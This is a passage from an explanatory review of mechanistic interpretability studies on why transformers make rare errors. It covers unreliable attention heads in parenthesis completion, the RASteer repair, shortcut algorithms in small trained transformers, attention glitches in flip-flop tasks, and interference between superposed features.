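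The label "faulty" therefore covers heads that consistently support a wrong token, heads that are right on one kind of prompt, and components whose small contributions follow no clear pattern. Only the first group resembles a competing mechanism.

The best component is head 30.0 in CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code. It attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open, and it is correct on almost 100% of prompts for all four numbers. Rai and colleagues point out that this is higher than the full model's average of 96%. The comparison favors the head because it has to rank only four tokens, while the model chooses from its whole vocabulary.

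On most of the prompts where CodeLlama fails to close four parentheses, head 30.0 must still be ranking the right token first. The information needed for the right answer therefore usually reaches layer 30, so an earlier step is unlikely to have lost the count altogether. On these prompts, either the head supports the right token too weakly or the other components oppose it too strongly.

Neurons are more limited than heads. A neuron can only scale its fixed output vector by a positive or negative activation, so it ranks the four tokens either in one order or in the reverse, and at most two of them can ever rank first. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama has an average activation of −1.04 when the line needs one closing parenthesis, which promotes ")". When the line needs four, the average is 1.29, which promotes "))))" but also ")))". Rai and colleagues call this side effect *noisy promotion*.

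To measure how common it is, they said that a component promotes a token if its score for that token is at least half its highest score for any token. For each closing token they built a set of prompts, half of which needed it, and calculated two shares:

- Recall is the share of prompts needing the token on which the component promotes it.
- Precision is the share of prompts on which the component promotes the token that actually need it.

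A component that raised all four tokens on every prompt would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. Most components scored low on both measures. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. The model usually answers correctly because many components raise the right token somewhat more than the wrong ones, much as the heuristic neurons do in Llama 3's arithmetic.

### A head that always supports two

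The clearest example of a faulty component comes from an earlier study of CodeLlama, *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025). Head 27.24 attends to much the same places as head 30.0 but promotes exactly two closing parentheses, however many the line needs. Head 27.24 is among the most helpful heads when the answer is "))", but it works against the right answer when the line needs three or four.

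The following invented numbers show how such a head could contribute to an error on "print(str(str(454":

| Component | Support for ")))" | Support for "))" | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 30.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Head 27.24 | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| All others | 1.1 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **3.5** | **3.8** | **−0.3** |

Head 30.0 pushes toward the right answer more strongly than any other single component pushes against it, but head 27.24 and the other components together outweigh it. The model therefore closes only two parentheses.

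Multiplying the output of head 30.0 by 1.5 would raise its contribution to the margin from 1.1 to 1.65. The margin would rise to 0.25, and the model would close all three parentheses. Rai and colleagues' repair works this way.

### Boosting the reliable heads

Their method, RASteer, ranks components by how many of the four numbers they handle with at least 70% accuracy, and breaks ties by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The researchers multiply the outputs of the highest-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, which they choose for each model on the tuning prompts. They boost the same components whatever the correct answer is, because in practice nobody would know it in advance.

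Boosting up to 60 heads raised accuracy to about 100% for every model and every number of parentheses, except for GPT-2 small on lines that needed four. Often far fewer heads were enough. Boosting five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to 100% on lines that needed three. On lines that needed four, about five heads produced most of the gain in GPT-2 XL, CodeLlama and Pythia, and about ten produced most of it in Llama 2.

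The effect of boosting depended on the choice of components. Boosting 60 neurons had no effect on GPT-2 XL when the line needed three closing parentheses. Rai and colleagues also tried boosting heads that patching had identified as important to the task. These worked about as well as RASteer heads in models with more than a billion parameters but failed in most of the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten RASteer heads gave about 100% accuracy on lines that needed four closing parentheses. Also boosting five heads from the patching circuit that act at earlier positions reduced accuracy to 4%.

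The repair did little harm to general coding ability. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, boosting 20 heads lowered CodeLlama's score from 30.48% to 29.87% and raised Pythia's from 10.36% to 10.97%, a change of one problem each. Llama 2 improved from 11.58% to 17.07%, or nine problems. With up to 60 heads boosted, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The parentheses prompts all follow one template, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that such synthetic data may exaggerate how well the method works.

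They also tried it on arithmetic, with operands and results between 0 and 500, and boosted the 30 heads with the highest recall. The results table labels the largest model "GPT-3 8b", but the paper's list of models includes Llama 3 8B but no GPT-3, so this is presumably a slip.

| Operation | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B (presumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 25.41% → 31.66% | 82.33% → 84.33% |
| Subtraction | 0.00% → 2.50% | 87.91% → 88.00% |
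| Multiplication | 14.41% → 34.66% | 74.08% → 80.08% |
| Division | 19.91% → 34.75% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

GPT-2 XL improved only on division, from 19.66% to 23.66%. Pythia's gains are large, but it still fails on most of these problems after boosting. In Llama 3, the larger model, which is usually right, boosting removed about 23% of the errors in multiplication, 11% in addition and less than 1% in subtraction. One possible reason it didn't remove more is that boosting targets heads, whereas neurons in Llama 3's later layers contribute heavily to the choice of number.

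### Outweighed or merely weak

Boosting the reliable heads would repair an error whether other components had outweighed them or they had merely run weakly.

Let S be what the boosted heads contribute to the margin and R what everything else contributes. If later components do not react to the boost, multiplying the heads' outputs by α gives

margin(α) = αS + R

In the invented example, S is 1.1 and R is −1.4, so any α above about 1.27 repairs the error. Whether R is unusually negative or S unusually small depends on their values when the model succeeds:

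| | S | R | Margin | Margin at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failed prompt | 1.1 | −1.4 | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| A typical success, if a competitor caused the error | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| A typical success, if the reliable heads ran weakly | 1.8 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The logit lens provides estimates of S and R for each prompt, and one could average them separately over successes and failures for CodeLlama and Pythia on lines that need four closing parentheses. Rai and colleagues instead report each component's accuracy, which depends on how it ranks the tokens and not on how much it adds to their logits. A head can rank the right token first on every prompt but support it only half as strongly on some prompts as on others.

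No such comparison is possible for GPT-2 XL on lines that need three closing parentheses, because the model never gets them right and so there are no values of S or R from correct predictions to compare with the errors. The largest improvement, from 0% to 100%, is therefore weak evidence about what causes a rare error in an otherwise reliable model.

The boosted heads are also not always reliable on the prompts they repair. Four heads in Pythia each reach 70% accuracy for two different numbers of closing parentheses. RASteer ranks these heads first, so they must be among the five whose boosting repairs most failures on lines that need four. But three of them reach 70% when the line needs one or two, the other does when it needs two or three, and none does when it needs four.

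They might still help by raising the score of "))))" without ranking it first. Two of the four are in layer 10 of Pythia's 32 layers, so boosting them also changes the input to many later components. The repair may therefore work by strengthening earlier steps of the computation, which would fit imperfect execution at least as well as competition.

Rai and colleagues took the top five heads in Pythia from their own ranking and the five from the patching circuit, then removed the one head that both lists contained. Boosting either remaining set of four raised accuracy to about 100%. They attribute this to redundant useful mechanisms. The result also suggests that several different interventions can correct the failures, so finding one that works is weak evidence about what caused them.

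GPT-2 small is a problem for the idea that the balance between reliable and unreliable heads decides the outcome. Like GPT-2 Medium, it has one head that reaches 70% when the line needs four closing parentheses, and its top 60 heads have a similar distribution of F1 scores. Yet boosting repairs GPT-2 Medium but not GPT-2 small. Rai and colleagues rule out both a shortage of accurate heads and unusually noisy promotion, and attribute the difference to an unexplored factor.

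The way components combine may be part of the explanation. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) analyses two-layer transformers that generate balanced parentheses of several types, and finds that they can solve the task even when their attention patterns do not resemble orderly matching of opening and closing parentheses. A head that looks faulty by itself may therefore belong to a combination that works. Rai and colleagues likewise note that their additive picture may overlook components that suppress noise.

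### Whether the repair is only a bias towards longer answers

A boost might also repair errors by pushing the model towards longer answers in general. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a repair of this kind in another task, where a fixed vector made one answer more likely without improving the reasoning. A small Llama model had to judge whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. Adding the vector to a late layer raised its accuracy on contradictions from 0% to 100%. On problems where the second statement did follow, the same vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, mostly because the model now reported contradictions that were not there.

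The parentheses repair passes a similar check. Boosting the same heads preserved the nearly perfect results on lines that needed one or two closing parentheses, so the models probably did not just start closing more. But if those correct answers had wide margins, a moderate bias towards ")))" and "))))" could also have left them unchanged. A stricter control would add a constant to the logit of each closing token, without boosting any head, and measure how many errors disappear.

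### When the count itself is wrong

Bracket errors can also arise inside the main circuit, without a competing mechanism. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, which makes circuits small enough to read in full. One circuit determines whether a list should end with "]" or "]]". An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

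An average is a poor substitute for a count of open brackets because it falls as a list gets longer. If each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. That is lower than the 0.1 of a flat list with one open bracket among 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on longer lists, and it did. Transformers of similar ability without the restriction on their weights failed in the same way.

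In Rai and colleagues' prompts, lines that need the same number of closing parentheses have nearly the same length, so this fault probably cannot explain why only some of those lines fail. It may be more relevant to Miller and colleagues' prompts, which had up to 12 opening parentheses, some already closed. CodeLlama failed on 20 of the 84 lines that needed three more closing parentheses, and all 20 had between nine and eleven opening parentheses. Miller and colleagues suspect that counting becomes harder as the number of opening parentheses grows. Head 27.24 also supports "))" on short lines, so its fixed preference does not explain why only the longer ones fail. That preference could still matter if a less certain count gives the right answer too little support to outweigh it.

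### Evidence that a faulty component follows a rule

Rai and colleagues write that unreliable components "introduce noise". If hundreds of small contributions with no common pattern work against the right answer, the errors would be noisy even though components outside the main circuit cause them. A competing mechanism has to support a particular answer for a reason that can be stated and tested on new prompts.

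Head 27.24 comes closest to a competing mechanism. It follows a definite rule, supporting "))" however many parentheses the line needs, which predicts that CodeLlama's errors on lines that need three or four should often be "))". Counting the wrong tokens would test this prediction, but it would not explain why CodeLlama closes four parentheses correctly after some numbers and not after others, because a constant preference for "))" is present in both cases. For head 27.24 to cause the failures, it would have to oppose the correct token more strongly on the prompts that fail.

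One could record how strongly the head supports "))" for each of the 900 numbers from 100 to 999, look for a property of the number, such as a repeated digit, that predicts strong support, and then test that property on lines with other functions and other comments. If the same numbers strengthened the head's support there and the model failed on them, the head would have a trigger of its own. If the numbers on which the model failed changed with every new comment, the opposition would be noise in the sense used here.

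Interventions would then have to show that head 27.24 causes the errors. Restoring its usual output on a failed prompt, with head 30.0 left unchanged, should produce the right answer. Inserting its unusually strong output into a successful prompt should make the model write "))". Miller and colleagues proposed suppressing such heads as future work, but the later experiments amplified reliable components.

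## Errors of small transformers trained on a single algorithm

CodeLlama was trained on a lot of ordinary code, so a head that always supports "))" may be useful elsewhere and harmful only on some lines. Researchers can avoid this complication by training a small transformer from scratch on one algorithm. They know the correct steps for every input and control how often each kind of input appears in training. The network also has no unrelated knowledge of names, phrases or code that could compete with the algorithm, so any rare errors must have another cause.

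### Adding one to a binary number

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers to add one to a binary number. The correct procedure calls itself on a shorter number:

s(1) = 10
s(b0) = b1
s(b1) = s(b)0

Here b is any positive binary number, and b0 means b followed by a 0. If the number ends in 0, the procedure changes that digit to 1. If it ends in 1, the procedure changes that digit to 0 and adds one to the rest. For 1011 (eleven), this gives s(1011) = s(101)0 = s(10)00 = 1100 (twelve).

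The network had two layers that read the input (the encoder) and two that wrote the answer one digit at a time (the decoder). It learned only from pairs of a number and its successor, up to 131,072 pairs. In one version of the task, it read and wrote the digits from left to right. The leading 1 had a different token from any later 1.

Once the output switched to its final run of 0s, one head in the last decoder layer kept attending to the last digit before the switch. An attention pattern alone does not show what a head does, so the researchers also intervened while the model was generating its output. When they changed digits that the model had already generated, it usually still completed the number correctly. When they gave some other digit the position signal that normally precedes the switch, the model produced a 1 followed by 0s from the next step on.

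They concluded that the model uses a shortcut rather than the recursive procedure. It works out how long the answer should be and where the last 0 of the input is, then copies everything before that 0, writes a 1 in its place and fills the remaining places with 0s. For 1011, it copies the leading 1, turns the 0 into a 1 and adds two 0s. A simple classifier recovered the depth of recursion from the encoder's vectors with only 13% to 14% accuracy on new inputs, which also fits a shortcut better than a recursive procedure.

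The shortcut has nowhere to start if the number contains no 0. The successor of 111 (seven) is 1000 (eight), but the model should write the leading 1 to the left of the original number, in the padding. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues found that the model failed on every input of this kind. It typically wrote the leading 1 and then stopped one 0 too early, so it gave 100 (four) as the successor of 111. In 91% of all the model's failures, the answer had one 0 too few.

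That figure is the basis for the claim that the reconstructed algorithm predicts 91% of failures. The algorithm predicts which inputs will fail, but it determines the wrong answer less clearly. At the missing position, the model could have written either an ordinary 1 or a leading 1, and the researchers learned which by observing the model.

Only 16 of the numbers from 1 to 131,072, or one in 8,192, consist of two or more 1s and no 0s in binary. A model that fails on all of them would still be right on 99.99% of that range, so training puts little pressure on it to abandon the shortcut. The failures were easy to see because the tests covered every possible depth of recursion.

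### A wrong rule that runs correctly

In these failures, the circuit correctly executes a rule that is wrong for some inputs. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found has a similar flaw, because it averages where it should count. In the other errors discussed so far, either a value inside the circuit strays from what the learned algorithm requires, or another mechanism outweighs the circuit.

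These errors could be called imperfect execution if the circuit is compared with the recursive procedure instead of the shortcut, but that description would suggest the wrong repair. Restoring a value to its usual level cannot help if the values are already at the level the shortcut requires. Unlike noise, the errors also occur on every input of this kind, and nearly always in the same way.

Other small transformers have made similarly regular errors. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) studies models that predict a number several steps ahead in the Collatz sequence, where an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number n by 3n + 1. A pattern inferred from the models' behaviour accounts for almost all of their correct predictions and about 90% of their errors on 100,000 test examples. The paper also cites earlier work in which three deterministic rules explained the errors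 of models trained to find greatest common divisors.

The task alone doesn't show which rule a network has learned. When Zhang, Tigges and colleagues reversed the order of the digits, the model used a different procedure. It wrote 0s until it reached the place for the first 1, wrote that 1, and copied the rest of the input. The researchers tested this by changing an early 0 to a 1 while the model was writing. In about 93% of cases, the model then copied the remaining digits without a mistake, as if it had reached the point where copying starts.

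With the same task and order of digits, the distinctive head appeared at a high learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, but not at a tenth of that rate. The model trained at the lower rate also followed the reconstructed shortcut less closely on longer numbers. The researchers also trained models only on numbers that ended in at most three 1s. The low-rate model was nearly perfect on its training data, but its accuracy fell more steeply on new numbers than the high-rate model's did.

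Two networks can therefore agree on almost all of their training data and still fail on different inputs. A reconstruction of one network's algorithm may not explain the other's errors, even if the two networks differ only in one training setting.

### Remembering a single bit

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, found less regular errors on a task that requires a model to remember only one bit. Each sequence consists of instructions followed by a 0 or a 1. The instruction w (write) stores the bit that follows it, i (ignore) means that the next bit doesn't matter, and r (read) asks for the stored bit. The sequence

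w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0

is valid because the last stored bit is 0. The sequence "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" is not, because the second write replaced the 0 with a 1.

The researchers trained transformers on sequences of 256 such pairs, in which 80% of the instructions were ignores and the rest were split evenly between writes and reads. After training, nearly every model correctly answered all 26,508 reads in a test set of the same kind. The researchers then tested the models on sparse sequences, with 98% ignores, and dense sequences, with 10%. Both kinds can occur under the training distribution but almost never do. The chance that the 50 instructions before a read are all ignores is about 1 in 70,000 in the training data and more than 1 in 3 in the sparse sequences.

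The transformers answered most of these reads correctly but made scattered mistakes, which Liu and colleagues call *attention glitches*, on both sparse and dense sequences. The error rate varied widely between models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. It also rose and fell during a single training run, even while the model made no errors on ordinary sequences. In the model the researchers checked, the wrong answers weren't concentrated at one distance from the last read or write.

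An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed set of memory values, made no errors on either kind of rare sequence in all 100 runs. It had 133,000 parameters, compared with 19 million in the study's standard transformer, and trained on a twentieth as many examples. A recurrent network can keep the stored bit in its memory until the next write, whereas a transformer has no such memory and has to find the latest write again at every read.

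Pretrained language models made similar errors on a version of the task written in words. In it, Alice turns a light on or off, Bob eats a banana or an apple, and the model has to output whether the light is on. Models with up to 20 billion parameters became less accurate as the story grew longer.

### Two ways for attention to miss the latest write

Liu and colleagues give two mathematical reasons why attention might fail at this task. One concerns how concentrated attention can be. Suppose the trained weights limit the match between any query and key to a score between −σ and σ. If the head attends to T positions, the largest share of attention that any one of them can receive is

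e^(2σ) / (e^(2σ) + T − 1)

With σ = 4, this limit is 85% for 512 positions and 42% for 4,096. In a long enough sequence, no position can receive nearly all the attention. Raju and Netrapalli also start their account of errors in large models with stray attention, whose effects accumulate over long tasks.

But the flip-flop test sequences were no longer than the training sequences, so length alone can't explain the errors. The researchers point out that attention to ignored bits is harmless if the head discards their values. Attention to older writes is more likely to cause errors, because the head has to treat their values as meaningful.

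Suppose that a head gives the latest write 20 times as much attention as each older one (an invented ratio) and that the model outputs the bit with the larger total. An error then requires the older writes of the wrong bit to outnumber those of the right bit by more than 20. By its end, a typical training sequence has about 25 older writes, and the chance of such an imbalance is roughly 1 in 100,000. A dense sequence has about 114, which raises the chance to roughly 1 in 40. The same head would therefore look perfect on typical sequences and make occasional errors on dense ones.

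This would be imperfect execution, because the algorithm requires all of the head's attention to go to the latest write and only most of it does. The errors would look random because they depend on how the old bits happen to be balanced between 0s and 1s, but anyone who knew the ratio could predict each one.

The other reason concerns position and applies even when attention is fully concentrated. To find the latest write, a head has to combine a token's identity with its position. Liu and colleagues analysed a network with one layer and one head, whose position signal grows in proportion to the place in the sequence. The score that position i gives to position j then includes a term c × i × j, where c depends on the trained weights.

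If c is positive, this term eventually makes a recent token that stores nothing outscore a write far back in the sequence, and if c is negative, it eventually makes an early write outscore the latest one. The head can work at every length only if c is exactly zero, and training on short sequences does little to push c that close to zero. In one experiment, a model trained on sequences of 500 tokens attended to the correct write early in a sequence of 834, but towards the end its attention drifted to tokens that contained no useful information.

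*TRA* (2025) proposes more generally that transformers fail on longer inputs because standard attention puts information about meaning and position in conflict. Both kinds of information contribute to the attention score inside the same head. If that head belongs to the main circuit, a poor balance between them is a flaw in the circuit's execution rather than competition between mechanisms.

Neither argument shows what happened in the larger transformers. The researchers did not restore a particular head's attention on a failed read to see whether the model then gave the right bit. Attention patterns alone could mislead, since some models attended most to an irrelevant token and still gave the right answer. The wrong answers also give no clue to the cause, because there are only two possible bits, as with the two names in IOI.

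### Whether the architecture or the training is at fault

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer can solve the flip-flop task up to any chosen length. *PaTH Attention* (2025) proves a similar result for a different way of encoding position, with an error rate below 1/n^100 on inputs of up to n tokens. However, *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) argues that transformers cannot solve the task in general, because standard attention with fixed numerical precision cannot locate the most recent write. It suggests that this explains the difficulty Liu and colleagues observed.

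These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. A network with fixed numerical precision may fail on arbitrarily long inputs, but may succeed if its precision or weights can grow with the chosen length. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. For sequences of 512 tokens, the effect of changing the training is therefore more informative than the proofs.

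| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Including many sparse and dense sequences in training | By far the largest reduction; no errors detected in 6 of 25 runs |
| More data of the original kind, or longer training | Fewer errors on sparse sequences but more on dense ones |
| Larger or smaller networks | No consistent trend |
| Randomly deleting half of the values in the token vectors during training | About 100 times fewer errors on sparse sequences |
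| Penalising attention that is spread over many tokens | About 10 times fewer errors |
| Fixed instead of learned position signals | Fewer errors on dense sequences, no clear benefit on sparse ones |

Liu and colleagues evaluated 10,625 transformers in total. Of the fixes they tried, only training on the rare sequences eliminated the errors completely. Penalising spread-out attention also introduced a new failure, in which a head attended sharply to the wrong write, often one near the beginning of the sequence.

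The six runs without a detected error suggest that the architecture can handle sequences of this length. Training on ordinary sequences seems to do little to determine how a model behaves on rare ones, so that behaviour depends on the random start and on when training stops. This would explain why the errors vary so much between runs. Even when training included the rare sequences, though, 19 of the 25 runs made at least one error.

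More recent work supports the view that transformers learn this kind of task inefficiently. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) studies tasks that require tracking a changing state. As the sequence length and the number of possible states increase, the amount of training data needed grows much faster for transformers than for recurrent networks. Transformers also learn separate solutions for different lengths, and training on one length helps little with another or even hurts performance. If the same is true of flip-flop sequences, training a model to find a write 10 instructions back may not help it much to find one 100 back.

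*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) finds that recurrence improves accuracy on sequences longer than those in training only if the model represents operations and positions suitably. Larger transformers with a fixed number of layers did not improve as much.

A transformer trained on only one task can still contain more than one way of reaching an answer, and these can compete. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) combines a recurrent part with attention and trains the network on a synthetic task that requires both tracking a state and retrieving earlier information. Attention tends to learn shortcuts that prevent the network from tracking the state properly. Training the attention part later avoids this. The competition here determines which solution the network learns, so it need not involve two finished mechanisms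 that disagree about a particular input.

### Different tasks fail for different reasons

The successor and flip-flop models fail for different reasons, and a broader comparison also found varied reasons for failure. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked seven theories of what transformers can do against experiments on tasks such as counting bits, looking up items in a list and adding binary numbers. They trained small transformers on each task, tested them on inputs up to eight times longer than any in training, and gave the same tasks to five pretrained language models.

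No theory predicted all the results. C-RASP, the most accurate for small transformers on inputs of familiar lengths, classified 16 of 19 tasks correctly. It describes a transformer as a program that counts earlier tokens with some property. Because it leaves out attention that depends on the content of a query, it wrongly predicts that transformers can't learn to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next. Theories in which each head selects a fixed number of tokens wrongly predict that transformers can't tell whether most of the bits in a string are 1s, which small transformers learned easily.

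Some failures arose in training. On parity, where a model has to say whether the number of 1s is odd, the small transformers couldn't fit strings of eight bits, of which there are only 256. Their accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%. One theory is that good settings of the weights are isolated and hard to find because changing any single bit changes the answer. Several other theories predict that transformers will fail on parity because they cannot express the solution, but that would not explain such low accuracy on short strings.

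In another task, small transformers had to determine whether a given link exists in a network of points. They failed with feedback only on the final answer, but could learn the task with feedback on every link.

No single way of encoding position worked for all tasks on longer inputs. For judging whether parentheses of one type were correctly nested, with no limit on depth, only one of 27 configurations worked, and only in one of its five runs. That configuration used no explicit position signal, but other tasks needed one. Heads in a model trained on many tasks have to share one kind of position signal, which may suit some algorithms better than others.

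The small transformers were also a poor guide to the pretrained models, which had to answer without writing out intermediate steps:

| Task | Small transformers trained on the task | Pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Are most of the bits 1s? | Solved, including on longer inputs | Failed as inputs grew |
| Which item is at a given place in a list? | Solved at every size tested | Failed as inputs grew |
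| Does a given link exist? | Failed | Solved |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | Failed | Failed |

Much smaller transformers can judge a majority, so a language model's failure to do so cannot come from a general inability of transformers. Interference from other skills could explain the failure, but Altabaa and colleagues also mention tokenization, the training data and the training procedure, and did not test these separately. GPT-5 solved most of the tasks when they let it reason before answering.

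This evidence applies only indirectly to rare errors. A task counted as solved if a model reached 90% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. On a question with two equally likely answers, a model could meet that standard and still answer wrongly 5% of the time, several times as often as GPT-2 small errs on IOI. A model may therefore still make errors on a solved task, and their causes could differ from the causes of complete failure.

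### A network that knows only indirect objects

If GPT-2 small's errors on IOI come from skills it learned for unrelated text, a transformer trained only on IOI should not make them. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained such networks on a simplified version of the task. Each input contains only three names and two markers, with no verbs, places or objects. The answer is "John" after "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" after "John Mary John". With six possible names, there are 60 possible inputs.

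A network with one layer and one attention head couldn't solve the task. It gave each of the two names in the input a probability of about 50%. A network with two heads, no MLPs and the same number of parameters chose the right name every time.

The two heads divide the work. To a first approximation, one head adds the same amount, a, to the logits of both names. The other adds b to the right name and subtracts b from the wrong one. The logits are then

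right name: a + b
wrong name: a − b

and the margin is 2b. The first head makes both names more likely than the four that don't appear, and the second chooses between them. In this simplified picture, the network would pick the wrong name only if the second head's contribution changed sign, and no variation in the first head could cause that. The real heads are less cleanly separated, since the second also adds some support to both names.

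The perfect score is weak evidence that removing other skills removes the errors. At GPT-2 small's error rate of just under 1%, a model would have a better than even chance of getting all 60 inputs right. Adhikari also trained the network on all 60 inputs in the task, so it could not be tested on new ones.

The simplified task also omits factors that seem to matter in GPT-2 small's errors. Its inputs contain no object, and confusion between similar names, such as Lisa and Katie, is unlikely because the eight-dimensional residual stream has enough room to give each of the eight tokens its own direction.

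When Adhikari removed the position signals and retrained the network, it chose the right name only about 70% of the time, and both heads had similar attention patterns. The input still contained enough information, because the right name is always the one that occurs once. The network also had no unrelated skill that could interfere, so the mistakes came from what this small network could compute or learn.

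A fairer comparison with GPT-2 small would be to train a network on IOI alone, but keep the task's original variety of names, places, objects and sentence templates, and then test the network on thousands of new combinations. If changing the object still altered the name the network chose, general knowledge of English could not be the reason. If the errors disappeared, one could add ordinary text to the training data and see whether they came back on the same prompts.

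## Interference between features as a source of noise

Adhikari's small network had eight dimensions for eight tokens, so each token could have its own direction. Language models represent far more features, such as topics, languages and grammatical roles, than their residual streams have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. This is called *superposition*. When one feature is active, later layers may respond slightly as if others were active too, which is a possible source of noise.

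### Two overlapping features

Suppose a model represents a feature for French text as the unit vector (1, 0) and a feature for cooking as the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). A later layer can read how active a feature is by taking the dot product of the residual stream with the feature's vector. In a French text about tax law, the stream contains (1, 0), so the readout for cooking is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, although it should be 0.

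A neuron can filter out such leakage by responding only above a threshold, say 0.7. The filter fails if several small leaks coincide. In this invented example, a third feature, for newspaper articles, overlaps with cooking by 0.3:

| Active features | Readout for cooking | Amount above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.6 | 0 |
| French and newspaper | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Cooking | 1.0 | 0.3 |

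The neuron responds two-thirds as strongly to a French newspaper article as to a recipe. If French newspaper articles are rare in the training data, training does little to correct the mistake.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why superposition works. If only a few features are active at once and the vector contains no other noise, an ideal decoder can recover all of them exactly, even if their directions overlap. The next layer of a real network is unlikely to be an ideal decoder, and if the vector contains any other noise, recovery depends on how much the active features overlap.

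Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) finds that networks can arrange features that often occur together so that they reinforce one another. If most French texts in the training data were recipes, a readout of 0.6 for cooking would be a reasonable guess for a French text, but it would still be misleading if the text was about tax law.

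### Connections that exist only because of overlap

Superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. A transformer doesn't store a separate weight for each pair of features, so researchers calculate these *virtual weights* by multiplying the matrices between one feature and the other. Because many features share the residual stream, some are connected only because their directions overlap.

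Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, call these connections *interference weights*. They demonstrate them in a network that has to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then restore them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how active each feature is, W compresses the list, Wᵀ expands it again, b is a set of thresholds, and ReLU turns negative values into 0. Ideally WᵀW would connect each feature to itself with weight 1 and to every other feature with weight 0, but with only 20 dimensions, some of the weights between different features can't be zero. Each of these weights is the dot product of two features' directions, like the 0.6 between French and cooking.

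Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. In the first, interference is the difference between each weight and the weight that an ideal, uncompressed network would have. In the second, a weight counts as interference if removing it does not increase the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training is meant to reduce.

They then trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them. They describe the results as very preliminary and ask readers to hold all the note's claims with low confidence.

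### A harmful connection in ACETYLCHOLINE

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, later found such connections in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, with 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN".

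Three paths contribute to this prediction, and none ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position favours "Mrs", the attention path favours "ely", and the MLP favours "ATION". The model correctly predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths support fairly strongly. The output token with the largest virtual weight from "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

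To examine such connections systematically, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and measured two properties.

A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

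effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. A large weight can be ineffective if the model almost never considers its target plausible. This is the case for "utions", whose weight from "IN" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

A weight's *helpfulness* is how much the average loss rises when someone removes it. The loss on one token is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. If the weight supports a wrong token, removing it changes the loss by

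ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))

which is negative when sw is positive. Since "utions" is never the right token after "IN", the connection can only do harm there.

How much harm the connection does depends on the rest of the prompt. Suppose it adds 3 to the logit of "utions" (an invented value). If "utions" has a probability of 0.1%, removing the connection lowers the loss by 0.001 nats. At 30%, removing it lowers the loss by 0.34 nats, and the connection could also have made "utions" outscore the right token.

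Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T". A sample of 1,111 weights from six kinds of connection across the model showed the same pattern. The most effective helpful weight of each kind was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, though helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

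Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss on new text by only 0.01 nats, from 3.38, but didn't leave a small, clean circuit. In another random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so removing only the unhelpful ones would still leave more than 100 million. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way of scoring weights would not help much, and that researchers need a better set of features. Some of the features they used responded to several unrelated things. Measuring helpfulness also took too much computation to do for every weight, even in a model this small.

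### Telling interference from a heuristic

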